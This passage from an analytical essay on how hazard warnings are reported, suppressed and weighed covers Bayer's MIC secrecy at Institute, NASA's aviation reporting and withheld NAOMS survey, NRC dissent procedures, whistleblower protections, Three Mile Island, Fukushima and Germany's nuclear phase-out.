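The Chemical Safety Board planned to present its early findings at a public meeting in Institute on 19 March 2009. The plant has a barge terminal on the Kanawha River, which brings it under the Maritime Transportation Security Act of 2002. That law restricts the release of information that could help someone attack a port or a ship. In February, Bayer's lawyers told the board that the restriction covered many of the documents it had already received.

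Bayer eventually marked about 2,000 pages, including safety studies, operating instructions and a map of the site. It also marked every page of the 24-page list of these documents. One of Bayer's outside lawyers told the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, to be "liberal" in removing such material from its own findings and to strike out any reference to equipment involving MIC or chlorine.

Some of this caution was reasonable. A plant full of poison is an obvious target, and Crawford told the same hearing that someone could drive through the front gate or cut through the fence by the river. The law also encouraged companies to overuse the label. Companies decided what to mark and risked a fine if they failed to mark something sensitive, but Bart Stupak, who chaired the hearing, said there was no fine for marking too much. A company lawyer acting in good faith might therefore have marked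 nearly everything to be safe.

But Bayer's documents show that security wasn't its original reason for seeking confidentiality. The only reason given in an internal presentation of 13 January 2009 was that the board might use the documents to recommend reducing or eliminating the MIC. Two weeks later a Bayer manager wrote to the Coast Guard, which enforces the law, suggesting a discussion that might "possibly discourage them from even seeking this information". Buckner conceded in written testimony that the company's claim was "motivated, in part, by a desire to prevent that public debate".

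Admissions like Bayer's are very rare. Officials and executives accused of withholding information nearly always say they were protecting the public, an informant or an investigation, and outsiders can seldom prove otherwise. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave security as its reason for removing the odds of a dam failure from a report on the Oconee reactors, and nobody has produced a document showing another motive. Bayer admitted its motive only after the committee obtained 200,000 pages of records, so the company probably had little choice.

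In the company's defence, Buckner said that Bayer had given the documents to the board, so the dispute was about what the board could tell the public. He acknowledged, though, that for about a week some managers had thought they could keep information from the board as well. He also said that outside lawyers who reviewed the documents classed only 12% as sensitive. This supports his claim that the company took advice, but it also suggests that most of the original labels were unnecessary.

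The Coast Guard reviewed the slides for the board's public meeting. Bresland told the committee that the Coast Guard wanted only one detail left out, the time of day when the plant moved MIC. The board held the meeting on 23 April, five weeks late, in front of several hundred people.

The five-week delay strained the board, which had only 37 employees, and they could have lost their jobs for disclosing protected information. Bresland said the dispute had "just about killed us". Bayer's secrecy forced the same team to pause its investigation of an unrelated explosion at a sugar refinery in Georgia, which had killed a number of workers.

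Congress changed the law in October 2009 so that companies can no longer use the security label to hide violations of the law, prevent embarrassment, or delay the release of information that transport security doesn't require them to protect. The remedy was quick and specific, and it came about because Bayer had overreached. If Bayer had marked 50 pages instead of 2,000, the board might have held its meeting on time and Congress might never have noticed the loophole.

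### A plan to marginalise the critics

The committee also obtained a memo in which a public relations firm, Ann Green Communications, advised Crosby on how to deal with local critics. "Our goal with People Concerned About MIC should be to marginalize them," the firm wrote. It recommended a similar approach to the Charleston Gazette, which it described as anti-business and a champion of environmental activists.

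The memo is good evidence of what the consultants recommended but weaker evidence of what Bayer did. Their advice amounted to discrediting the newspaper by attacking its motives. Henry Waxman, the chairman of the full committee, said that the company had tried to marginalise the group and the newspaper. But the hearing dealt mostly with the emergency response and the security labels, and didn't establish what steps the company took against the group or the newspaper.

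If Bayer did follow the advice, the approach failed badly. The Gazette reported the memo on the day of the hearing. Two days later Maya Nye, the residents' spokeswoman, told the board's public meeting that people were tired of "smoke and mirrors and cagey nonanswers".

Some of the accusations against Bayer were weaker. The committee said the company had removed and destroyed the blast blanket around the MIC tank, and newspapers reported this as destruction of evidence. During the hearing, Stupak said he had just been told by email that part of the blanket was still at the plant, and Bresland indicated that his investigators had been able to look at it. Video cameras near the explosion had not recorded it because someone had disconnected them from the recorder. Stupak called this one of several facts that raised concerns about an orchestrated effort at secrecy. But nobody expected the explosion,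 so carelessness is a more likely explanation for the missing video than a cover-up.

### Was it safer to store MIC?

At the hearing, Stupak asked Buckner to commit to a safer technology that would eliminate the MIC stockpile. Buckner refused. He also wouldn't promise to let an independent expert review the plant's use of MIC, saying he would first have to discuss it with the people who ran the plant.

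Crosby then defended storing MIC on technical grounds, which was the closest Bayer came to answering its critics' main claim. Four separate units at Institute used the chemical. To avoid storing it, he said, Bayer would need a small MIC plant beside each unit, and each plant would have to start and stop with the unit it supplied. Starting and stopping are the most dangerous parts of running a chemical process. He thought it safer to make MIC in one place and keep two or three days' supply.

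The explosion had just shown how dangerous start-ups can be, so this argument deserved a reply. However, it considers how often something might go wrong and overlooks how much MIC could escape. If four small plants leaked ten times as often as one large tank, but each leak released 50 pounds instead of 13,800, ten small leaks would release 500 pounds in total, less than 4% of the large leak. These figures are invented, and workers beside the small plants might still be worse off. But people living outside the fence had much more reason to fear a single large release.

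DuPont's experience also weakened Crosby's argument, since its process had been running for two decades, but it wasn't conclusive because DuPont wasn't supplying four different units. Bresland said the board would ask Bayer what prevented it from doing what DuPont had done, and that cost would be part of the answer. Buckner's reluctance to agree to an independent review made the company's argument less convincing, because a review could have compared the two designs properly.

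### Why the MIC went

The company's position changed within months. In May 2009, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Committees Request Full Review Of Bayer's Continued Use*, the leaders of the relevant House and Senate committees asked the Chemical Safety Board to examine how Bayer could reduce or end its use of MIC, and at what cost. Bayer then decided to cut its MIC stockpile substantially. It did not rebuild the wrecked methomyl unit, stopped making two of its MIC-based pesticides, and spent more than $25 million redesigning MIC production. The new design eliminated the above-ground tanks, including the one the explosion had nearly hit.

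The explosion and the pressure that followed are the most likely reasons for this cut. Residents had been asking for it for 25 years, and four owners had declined. The chemistry hadn't changed in 2009, but two men had died, Congress had read the company's files, and the board was preparing recommendations. Bayer also had a commercial reason to simplify the site, since it would have had to pay to rebuild the wrecked unit.

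By cutting its MIC stockpile, Bayer also reduced the scrutiny that might have led to a larger concession. The board had promised to examine in detail whether the plant could do without MIC altogether. In January 2010 it narrowed its investigation because Bayer was reducing the stockpile, according to Ward (2010), in *Board Narrowing Scope of Bayer Mic Investigation*. The board was also partly avoiding duplication, since the National Academy of Sciences was to study the broader questions with $600,000 from Congress.

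MIC production finally ended, probably because of the loss of the products that needed it. In December 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned carbofuran, a pesticide that another company made from MIC at Institute. In August 2010 the EPA announced an agreement with Bayer to phase out aldicarb because of concerns about its toxicity, according to ISHN's *NAS completes study on toxic storage at Bayer CropScience*. That left Bayer with one other MIC-based pesticide, carbaryl. In January 2011 Bayer announced that it would stop making both aldicarb and carbaryl during 2012 and give up MIC completely.

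The $25 million Bayer spent on a better way of making MIC is the best evidence for this explanation, since a company that already meant to stop making it would hardly have spent so much. Bayer apparently expected to continue with a smaller stockpile, and changed its mind when the EPA's decisions left it with too little to make. The EPA was acting on the dangers of the pesticides, while the people of Institute had mostly been worried about the factory.

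If aldicarb had remained legal and profitable, the residents would probably have had to settle for the smaller stockpile. That would still have removed most of the hazard, and it is the part of the outcome that they and their allies can most fairly take credit for.

The accident also changed the rules on emergencies. In 2009, West Virginia passed a law that requires plants handling the most dangerous chemicals to notify the authorities within 15 minutes of discovering an emergency, or face a fine of up to $100,000. The county's call centre adopted its own rule, which lets the emergency director advise people to stay indoors if a company hasn't provided good information within 15 minutes of the first call. The call centre's rule is more robust than the law because it works even when the company says nothing.

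The U.S. Chemical Safety Board published its final report on 20 January 2011. It had asked OSHA and the EPA to jointly inspect the whole plant, and OSHA opened an inspection of the MIC unit that March. In January 2013 the board closed those recommendations as no longer applicable (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2013).

The board also noted in its report that the Kanawha Valley, like Contra Costa County, has many plants that handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals, and that a similar inspection programme would probably help prevent accidents there. At the time, Kanawha County still had no authority to take part in safety reviews at any of the valley's plants.

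## Can warnings be collected without a public fight?

NASA's confidential reporting system collects about 10,000 warnings a month from American aviation, and hardly any cause a public argument. Getting someone to act on a confidential warning is harder than collecting it.

### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in bad weather. Its crew misunderstood a controller's clearance, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for sharing such details with other airlines.

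The FAA agreed to pay for a reporting system but asked NASA to run it, because the FAA recognised that its power to punish people "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", in words quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

A pilot, mechanic or anyone else who has seen or made a mistake sends NASA a form. An analyst with experience in that part of aviation reads it and removes anything that could identify the sender. NASA stamps the date on the part of the form with the sender's name and returns it to the sender as proof of the report.

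Proof of filing matters because the immunity is limited. The FAA cannot use a report to discipline the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the person has had a clean record for the past five years and the report was filed within ten days. The two SabreTech mechanics who signed for safety caps that did not exist probably could not have relied on this waiver, because it excludes deliberate violations.

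If a report suggests a wider hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever has the authority to fix it, such as an airport or the FAA, but it can't order them to act. Other reports go into a public database or a monthly newsletter. NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or one for every 246 reports. Most reports probably describe familiar slips that need no alert.

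The system is also better at picking up some hazards than others. More than half of February's reports came from airline and air-taxi pilots, and only 3% came from mechanics, although bad maintenance work put the oxygen generators on ValuJet Flight 592. (Many airlines have their own reporting schemes for mechanics.)

NASA credits the reports with helping to bring about changes including the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans unnecessary conversation and tasks at critical stages of a flight, and the collision-warning equipment that airliners now carry. This account comes from the programme's own anniversary newsletter, and the reports were rarely the only cause. For example, an Eastern Air Lines crew had been chatting before a fatal crash in September 1974, which was reason enough for a sterile cockpit rule. NASA concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

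### Why the number of reports doesn't measure danger

It is tempting to treat a falling number of reports as a sign of safer flying. But the number depends on two things:

reports = (events that happen) × (share of them that people report).

If 1,000 pilots a year stray from their assigned altitude and 10% of them report it, there will be 100 reports. If better training then halves the number of errors and a publicity campaign raises the share reported to 30%, there will be 150 reports, a 50% increase even though flying has become safer.

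ACSF, a safety group for charter operators, received 210 reports from its members in January 2025 and 146 in June. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that better weather, better training or less willingness to report may explain the drop.

The immunity distorts the count further, because a pilot who may have broken a rule has a much stronger reason to file than one who noticed a badly designed runway sign and would report it only out of public spirit. Voluntary reports are therefore good for discovering that a hazard exists, and one would have been enough in the TWA case, but they can't show how common a hazard is.

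### The survey NASA would not release

NASA tried to solve this problem with a survey, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS). Interviewers telephoned a sample of pilots every week and asked about events such as near collisions. About 24,000 pilots gave half-hour interviews between 2001 and 2004, according to SpaceNews. About 80% of those asked agreed, so willingness to report should have distorted the results much less than it does when pilots have to come forward themselves.

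The sample was also large enough to make a doubling of the danger obvious. If 1% of the pilots had recently had a near collision, about 240 would have mentioned it, and chance would rarely have moved that number by more than 30 or so.

NASA ended the project without fully analysing the results. When the Associated Press (AP) requested the data under the Freedom of Information Act, NASA refused. Its final letter to the AP said that release could "materially affect the public confidence in, and the commercial welfare of" airlines, according to AviationPros' *Airline Profits Not Valued More Than Safety, NASA Says*. Bayer made a similar admission about its pesticide plant, but it came out only after Congress had obtained the company's files.

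At a House science committee hearing on 31 October 2007, NASA's administrator said he had learned of the refusal only the week before (Griffin, 2007, *Statement of Michael D. Griffin*). He apologised for it and promised to release what the law allowed. Members of both parties were unimpressed, and the committee's senior Republican on investigations called the situation "a mess of NASA's own causing" (Insurance Journal, 2007). The project had cost $11.3 million.

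Griffin said the real reasons for the refusal were to protect pilots' anonymity and airlines' confidential information. The concern about anonymity deserves respect, because a detailed account of a rare event can identify a pilot even without a name, and pilots who feel betrayed will not answer the next survey. The concern about confidentiality was weaker, because NASA itself said the data named specific airlines only a few times, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Committee Members Urge NASA to Speed Release of Air Safety Survey Data*.

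NASA released part of the data on New Year's Eve. Six weeks later, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2008) was still complaining that nobody outside the agency had full access.

Whether the survey contained bad news is less clear. An unnamed person familiar with the results told the Associated Press that pilots had reported at least twice as many near collisions as other government systems showed. That could be true, since those systems miss events that nobody reports. But a near collision between two airliners involves at least four pilots, and scaling up the answers without allowing for this would count it once for each pilot. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, judged that NASA had designed the survey appropriately but problems with the sample complicated the analysis. The same year, a National Academies committee advised against using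 the released data to estimate rates or trends.

NASA could have published those cautions with the results in 2005. Withholding the data made an uncertain finding look suppressed, and NASA lost several years in which statisticians could have improved the survey.

### Formal dissent at the NRC

A regulator's own staff may also think it has made a dangerous decision. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission created a procedure for staff to raise such disagreements in about 1976, "apparently in response to technical concerns being raised publicly" by some of them, according to a history in an NRC document. One staff member, Robert Pollard, had resigned over the Indian Point reactors that year.

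The NRC has two formal routes for dissent. Staff asked to approve a draft document can refuse and explain why, which the NRC calls non-concurrence (Lochbaum, 2015, *Chillin’ at the NRC*). Once the agency has settled its position, an employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion.

Under the procedure the NRC (2023) adopted for these opinions, employees should first talk to their supervisors. If that fails, the employee submits the opinion in writing, and the agency consults the employee in setting up a panel of colleagues who know the subject. The panel reports to a senior manager, usually the head of an office or region, who decides and must give reasons. The agency aims to finish within 135 business days. An employee who loses can appeal to the agency's top staff official, or in some cases to the commissioners. The appeal should take no more than another 77 business days,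 which brings the total to about ten months.

The people who decide can change the agency's position, so employees can get more than a hearing. The rules also forbid reprisals and leave employees free to go to the inspector general or Congress. One weakness is that a manager whose office took the disputed position may make the first decision.

Few people use the procedure. The NRC (2014) counted 28 opinions filed since 2004. One was withdrawn, and 24 had led to decisions. The agency had nearly 4,000 staff at the time, so this is about one filing a year for every 1,400 employees. The low number could mean that informal conversations settle most disagreements, or that people are afraid to file.

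One of the 28 came from Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. In 2013 he argued that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that the plant should shut down until its owner proved that the equipment could withstand the shaking. The NRC rejected his opinion and his appeal in 2014, and the public learned of the dispute that August through the Associated Press. The NRC still gave Peck a panel, written reasons and an appeal, which is far more than Arthur Tamplin got from the Atomic Energy Commission.

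The evidence that people are afraid to file is fairly strong. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000) found that cases could go on for years and that staff strongly believed filing would harm their careers. The office's staff survey, *2015 NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2016), still listed the procedures for differing views among the agency's three main areas for improvement.

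In that survey, 68% of employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 64% thought that "truth can be taken up the chain of command without fear of reprisal". A fifth had heard of someone who got a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view. That figure is the least informative of the three, because hundreds of people may have heard about the same colleague. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* took these figures from an internal NRC study completed in 2018.

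The study also asked people who had filed opinions what happened to them. Everyone who responded in 2016 felt excluded from work and passed over for promotion, Utility Dive reported. However, the Union of Concerned Scientists, which published the criticism, conceded that the 2016 figures could represent a single person.

The NRC has since rewritten the procedure twice, most recently in March 2026. The latest revision is meant to greatly reduce the time each case takes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). It is part of a wider effort to license reactors faster, prompted by a 2024 law and a presidential order. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that supports new reactors, had argued for quicker reviews scaled to how much a dispute matters for safety.

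Dissenters may also benefit from faster reviews. On 15 July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop its requirement that plants keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". If an employee had filed an opinion that day, the agency would have had until about late January 2027 to decide under the 2023 timetable, and by then the rule might be nearly final. But a faster review helps only if the panel still has time to check the dissenter's calculations.

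In September 2026 two senior Democrats on the congressional committees that fund the NRC, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, asked the agency for every non-concurrence and differing opinion about its current overhaul, which covers 27 sets of new rules. Their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), also asked how managers had replied. Written dissent gives Congress something specific to request, even when managers have rejected the objection. But some employees may be more reluctant to write memos if they expect them to be used in a political dispute.

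### What the law protects

American law protects many people who report hazards. Workers at nuclear plants and their contractors have been covered since 1978, and airline workers since 2000. Someone who loses a job after raising a safety concern has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department in the nuclear industry, and 90 days at an airline. The worker has to show that the warning contributed to the dismissal. To avoid liability, the employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. The department can order the employer to reinstate the worker and pay lost wages.

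These laws deal with what happened to the person, and an employer can comply without fixing the hazard. They also work slowly, and mostly after the harm has occurred.

Estimates of how often retaliation happens vary widely, mainly because researchers study different people. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, covers 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. Of the employees named as whistleblowers, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. When the US Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed federal employees in 2010, about a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had experienced threats or reprisals. The survey figure is probably closer to the ordinary risk, because cases often become famous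 when they go badly, but it is still high enough to deter a sensible person from reporting a hazard they are unsure about.

Winning a case is difficult too. The law professor Richard Moberly found in 2007 that only 3.6% of whistleblowers won at the first stage during the first three years of a law protecting employees who report financial fraud. The Labor Department agency that handled those complaints also handles nuclear and airline complaints. Some of the complaints were surely weak, and the figure understates how many employees got something because some settled.

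A regulator can also step in before anyone is fired. In 2026 an NRC inspection found a "chilled work environment" at the nuclear company Holtec, meaning employees did not feel free to raise concerns, and the agency sent Holtec a public letter about it (NRC, 2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) reports that the NRC opened more investigations into alleged retaliation in fiscal year 2025 than in the year before, but still far fewer than before the pandemic. As with pilots' reports, the drop since before the pandemic may reflect less retaliation or fewer people willing to complain.

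### Publicity as enforcement

Publicity puts pressure on the firm instead of relying on its goodwill. The best evidence that it can work comes from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, which began issuing press releases about employers with serious violations in 2009. It generally did so only when the fines reached a set amount, usually $40,000.

The economist Matthew Johnson used this cutoff in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020). A factory fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA tells the local press only about the first. Johnson compared later inspections of nearby workplaces in the same industry. Within five kilometres, those near an employer fined just above the cutoff had 73% fewer violations than those near an employer fined just below it. Injuries fell as well.

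Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The figure covers only the effect on other employers, who presumably feared similar coverage, not on the employer named in the release. Each press release also depends on an inspection, so OSHA could not replace inspections with publicity.

A more serious limit is that OSHA was publicising violations its inspectors had already documented. Many warnings about reactors or aircraft concern a hazard that nobody has proved, and publicity spreads a mistaken warning as easily as a correct one. Employers in Johnson's study also knew they could avoid the next press release by following the rules, but an airline that reads about an unexplained crash may not know what to change.

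### What to keep secret

Confidential reporting works best when the people who know about a hazard would be blamed for it and the people who could fix it have no reason to resist. This was the case after the near miss at Dulles, when warning TWA's pilots would have cost the airline almost nothing. Confidential reporting works much less well when those in charge already know about the hazard and have decided not to act. Bayer, for example, already knew about its stockpile of poison in West Virginia, so residents near the plant would have told it nothing new by reporting the stockpile confidentially. Publicity works better in such cases, especially when the facts are well established.

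A warning contains both a name and a claim, and an agency can keep the name secret while publishing the claim. NASA's reporting system hides the name and publishes much of the claim. In its NAOMS survey, the agency promised pilots confidentiality and then cited that promise to withhold results, most of which it could have published without naming anyone. Japanese officials wrongly gave Kei Sugaoka's name to the company he had accused and kept his claim from the public for two years. The American nuclear industry's confidential plant ratings are a compromise, shared with executives at rival companies but not with residents.

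Anonymity can make a warning harder to investigate. Once NASA has returned the sender's details, it can't ask that person more questions, and a regulator may be unable to check an anonymous claim. A name also helps outsiders judge whether a critic had access to the facts.

Computer security researchers often report a flaw privately to the company that makes the software, then publish it after a fixed period, commonly 90 days, whether or not the company has repaired it. The deadline gives the company time to act but prevents it from suppressing the report. This works because the researcher can usually demonstrate the flaw and the company can send out a repair quickly. Peck could not demonstrate an earthquake or offer a quick repair, and a plant owner who disagreed with him could reasonably say that 90 days was not enough to study the geological faults.

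## When were the critics wrong, and what did heeding them cost?

Acting on a mistaken warning can kill people too, which gives regulators a serious argument for resisting an alarm. An evacuation can kill hospital patients, and closing a reactor usually means burning more coal or gas. Critics can also be right about a danger but propose a remedy that does more harm.

### The hydrogen bubble

The most frightening warning of the Three Mile Island accident came from the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and it was wrong. By 30 March 1979, two days into the accident, a bubble of hydrogen had collected at the top of the steel vessel that held the damaged core. Hydrogen needs oxygen to burn, and Joseph Hendrie, the NRC's chairman, knew that radiation splits water into both gases. His rough calculations made him worry that the bubble might ignite and break the vessel.

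NRC staff telephoned experts around the country. By Sunday morning Roger Mattson, the engineer coordinating the work, and his colleagues had agreed that the bubble already contained 5% oxygen, enough to burn, and that the oxygen was rising by about 1 percentage point a day and would make the bubble explosive at about 11%. They did not expect an immediate fire, because they could see nothing that would light it.

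There was no free oxygen in the vessel, because with so much hydrogen present any oxygen turned straight back into water. Victor Stello, an NRC engineer at the plant, had argued this all along, and a colleague who worked through Saturday night agreed with him. PBS reports that Mattson's team had used the wrong formula. According to *Three Mile Island*, they had mostly asked the wrong question, which was how fast oxygen would build up rather than whether it could build up at all. When Mattson asked on Sunday afternoon whether it could, some of the same experts changed their answers.

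By then the public had heard about the bubble. On Saturday Hendrie told reporters that a precautionary evacuation might be prudent, and that evening the Associated Press reported that the bubble could reach a critical point within two days. About 42,000 people left home that night and the next day. *Mental Health Consequences of the Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima* gives a total of 144,000 for the whole accident. Some probably feared an atomic explosion, which a reactor of this kind can't produce. In a Harris poll that April, 66% of respondents thought a failed nuclear plant could cause one.

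The NRC was right to investigate the bubble, since nobody knew the state of the core, but it handled the correction badly. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that by late Sunday afternoon the NRC knew there was no danger of an explosion, but it did not announce its mistake that day or tell the governor. On Monday Harold Denton, its spokesman at the site, said only that his concern was "diminishing" and that the earlier oxygen estimate had been very conservative. The NRC owed a clear correction to the people who had fled because of the faulty calculation.

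### Cancer around Three Mile Island

Federal experts estimated soon after the Three Mile Island accident that its radiation would cause less than one fatal cancer among everyone living within 50 miles. Most later studies support that estimate. In 1990 a Columbia University team under Maureen Hatch reported a small rise in cancer within ten miles of the plant in 1982, but found no link to radiation. A University of Pittsburgh team under Evelyn Talbott followed 32,135 people who had lived within five miles and found almost no difference between observed and expected cancer through 1998. *Thyroid cancer characteristics in the population surrounding three mile island* (2012) found no statistically significant difference in how often thyroid cancer occurred.

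In 1997 Steve Wing and colleagues at the University of North Carolina reanalysed the Columbia data and concluded instead that radiation had increased leukaemia and lung cancer. Hatch and her co-authors called Wing's article "tendentious and unbalanced".

Talbott's team also found a slight excess of cancer among people with higher estimated exposures, but she pointed out that a couple of such results are likely by chance in 20 or more analyses. If each of 20 independent comparisons has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is

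1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

Wing's best objection was that researchers who trusted the official dose estimates could not treat any excess of cancer they found as evidence of harm from radiation. Wing, Richardson and Hoffmann (2010), in *Cancer Risks near Nuclear Facilities*, point out that those estimates implied an increase in cancer of less than 0.05%. In a population that would have had 2,000 cancers anyway, that is at most one extra case, while chance alone often moves the total by 45 or so. Researchers who accepted the estimates had to look for another cause, and the Columbia team considered stress.

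The evidence favours the officials, although the cancer studies were too small to rule out a handful of cases. The dose estimates might still be wrong. *Radiobiological shot noise explains Three Mile Island biodosimetry* cites hundreds of residents who described hair loss, vomiting and reddened skin, which can be symptoms of a very large dose. But if many people had received doses that large, the cancer studies would probably have found a clear increase in the worst-affected places.

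### Evacuation and screening at Fukushima

Evacuation after the Fukushima accident has probably killed far more people than the radiation will. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) cite an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projection of 130 from radiation. Fukushima Prefecture has officially certified more than 2,300 deaths from the disaster's indirect effects, such as interrupted medical care and the strain of displacement, but some of these people were fleeing the earthquake and tsunami, not the reactors. About 50 patients from hospitals and nursing homes died during or soon after the first hurried evacuation.

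The radiation figure is much less certain. The 2012 model behind it gave a range of 15 to 1,100 deaths. The United Nations committee on the effects of radiation reported in 2021 that it knew of no harm to residents' health directly attributable to radiation, and that any future increase in cancer would probably be too small to detect.

These numbers show that moving very sick people without doctors or a destination was more dangerous than letting them wait for proper transport. That doesn't mean Japan should have left everyone where they were. Radiation deaths are low partly because people left, and in the first days nobody knew how much radioactivity would escape.

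Fukushima prefecture offered thyroid ultrasound scans to everyone who had been 18 or younger at the time of the 2011 nuclear accident, about 370,000 people, and has found more than 300 confirmed or suspected cancers. The epidemiologist Toshihide Tsuda and colleagues argued in 2015 that the cancer rate was about 30 times the usual one and that radiation was the likely cause. Most specialists attribute the increase to the screening itself, because scanning healthy children reveals small tumours that would otherwise have gone unnoticed for decades, or for life.

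The specialists are probably right, because the children's thyroid doses were far lower than after Chernobyl, where about 1,800 childhood cases appeared in Belarus, Ukraine and Russia between 1990 and 1999. Unnecessary scans can lead to unnecessary surgery, and in 2018 an international expert group advised against screening whole populations after nuclear accidents. But if the prefecture stopped screening now, many parents would suspect it of hiding the results.

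### The cost of closing reactors

Japan also shut down all its other reactors after the accident and burned more fossil fuel, so electricity prices rose. The economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi used this sudden change to estimate how higher prices affected people's health. They found that households used less energy and that more people died in very cold weather. Their first draft, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), stated that the higher prices had killed more people than the accident. The 2020 brief concludes only that this was "likely" within four years if the estimates hold for the whole country.

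For that to be true, higher prices would have had to kill more than about 1,360 people in four years, or 340 a year. About 1.25 million people die in Japan every year, so the economists are trying to detect a change of roughly 0.03%. An effect that small could be real, but the estimate depends heavily on the statistical model.

A bigger objection is to comparing the shutdown with the Fukushima accident, which closing the other reactors could not undo. The benefit of closing them was in preventing another accident, and Japan had good reason to doubt its regulators' assurances about the remaining plants. If the old regulator had been trustworthy, the government might have kept some reactors running, so the people who dismissed earlier warnings are partly responsible for the harm the shutdown caused. The government could also have subsidised heating for the poor. On the other hand, the price-based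 estimate leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution.

Deaths from air pollution were the main cost in Germany, which closed more than half its nuclear capacity in the years after Fukushima. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly records from power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate how the other plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They put the cost to society at about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. Their 2019 draft estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*.

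The published version by Jarvis and colleagues (2022) lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. That still looks like far more than the accidents avoided were worth. The world had three severe reactor accidents in the 32 years to 2011, or about one per 4,700 reactor-years. This is a rate that critics of the industry would accept, and it is about twenty times the official one. Say that an accident costs €200 billion, roughly the scale of the Japanese government's estimates for Fukushima. Closing ten reactors then saves an average of

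10 ÷ 4,700 × €200 billion ≈ €430 million a year.

An accident in crowded Germany might cost more, but it would have to cost about seven times as much to match even the lowest estimate.

The German critics of nuclear power may have been right that official accident estimates were too low, but the policy they won still seems to have led to more deaths. Supporters of the phase-out can fairly answer that coal caused these deaths. Germany could have closed its coal plants first, and the study measures the harm from closing the reactors first instead. But a government that closes reactors in a hurry has to use the power stations it has.

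### Sorting a thousand warnings

False alarms also burden a regulator's staff. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 warnings a year, and 10 of them point to a grave defect. In its first review, the agency flags 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags only 10% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave defect | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No grave defect | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

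Only 9 of the 108 flagged warnings are real, or 1 in 12. An inspector who checks 20 of them has about a 15% chance of finding no real ones, and could easily conclude that the warnings are worthless. Inspectors who are neither lazy nor corrupt may then start to skim, and if they do, they will miss real defects without noticing, because most of the warnings they skim are harmless.

The agency could add a second review. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent of the first's, about 18 warnings will remain, 8 of them real. Inspectors would take those seriously, but the second review would have screened out another real warning.

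Whether that is a good trade depends on the costs. A warning is worth checking when

(chance that it is right) × (cost of missing a real defect) > cost of checking.

If a check costs $50,000 and a missed defect costs $20 million on average, it is worth spending up to $1.7 million to check each flagged warning, so the agency should check all 108. It is worth spending only about $22,000 to check a warning the review did not flag, so the agency should not check those. If a missed defect would cost $1 billion instead, the agency should check all 1,000 warnings. But if the only way to check is to shut a plant at a cost of $5 million, and a missed defect costs $20 million, the agency should not check even the flagged warnings.

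This is why quick checks are so useful. Reading a contractor's original report takes so little effort that a regulator can do it even for warnings that are probably wrong, whereas closing a country's reactors is too disruptive to do for such warnings.

### Judging by what was known

After an accident, the warning that came true is easy to find, and it looks much clearer than it did when it was one of a thousand. In the example above, a reasonable agency still misses one serious defect a year, and an inquiry would find the letter that described it.

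Judging a decision by its outcome can be misleading, as the Three Mile Island accident shows. About half the core melted, but nobody knew this until cameras and core samples revealed it years later. According to *Three Mile Island*, if NRC officials had known during the crisis, they would have recommended a full-scale evacuation, perhaps out to 20 miles, an area where more than 600,000 people lived. That would have been the right decision on the evidence, but unnecessary in hindsight, because the containment held and very little dangerous radioactivity escaped.

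It is fairer to ask what distinguished the warning from others at the time and what it would have cost to check. Some officials fail this test even without hindsight. TEPCO could have given its regulator the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate in 2008 at almost no cost, even if it doubted the figure. By contrast, nobody could have predicted from the FAA's February 1996 report on ValuJet that mislabelled oxygen generators would cause a fire.

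### Correcting a critic

Officials are entitled to say that a critic is wrong. They are correcting the critic, rather than just managing dissent, if they publish the data, answer the claim itself and say what finding would change their minds.

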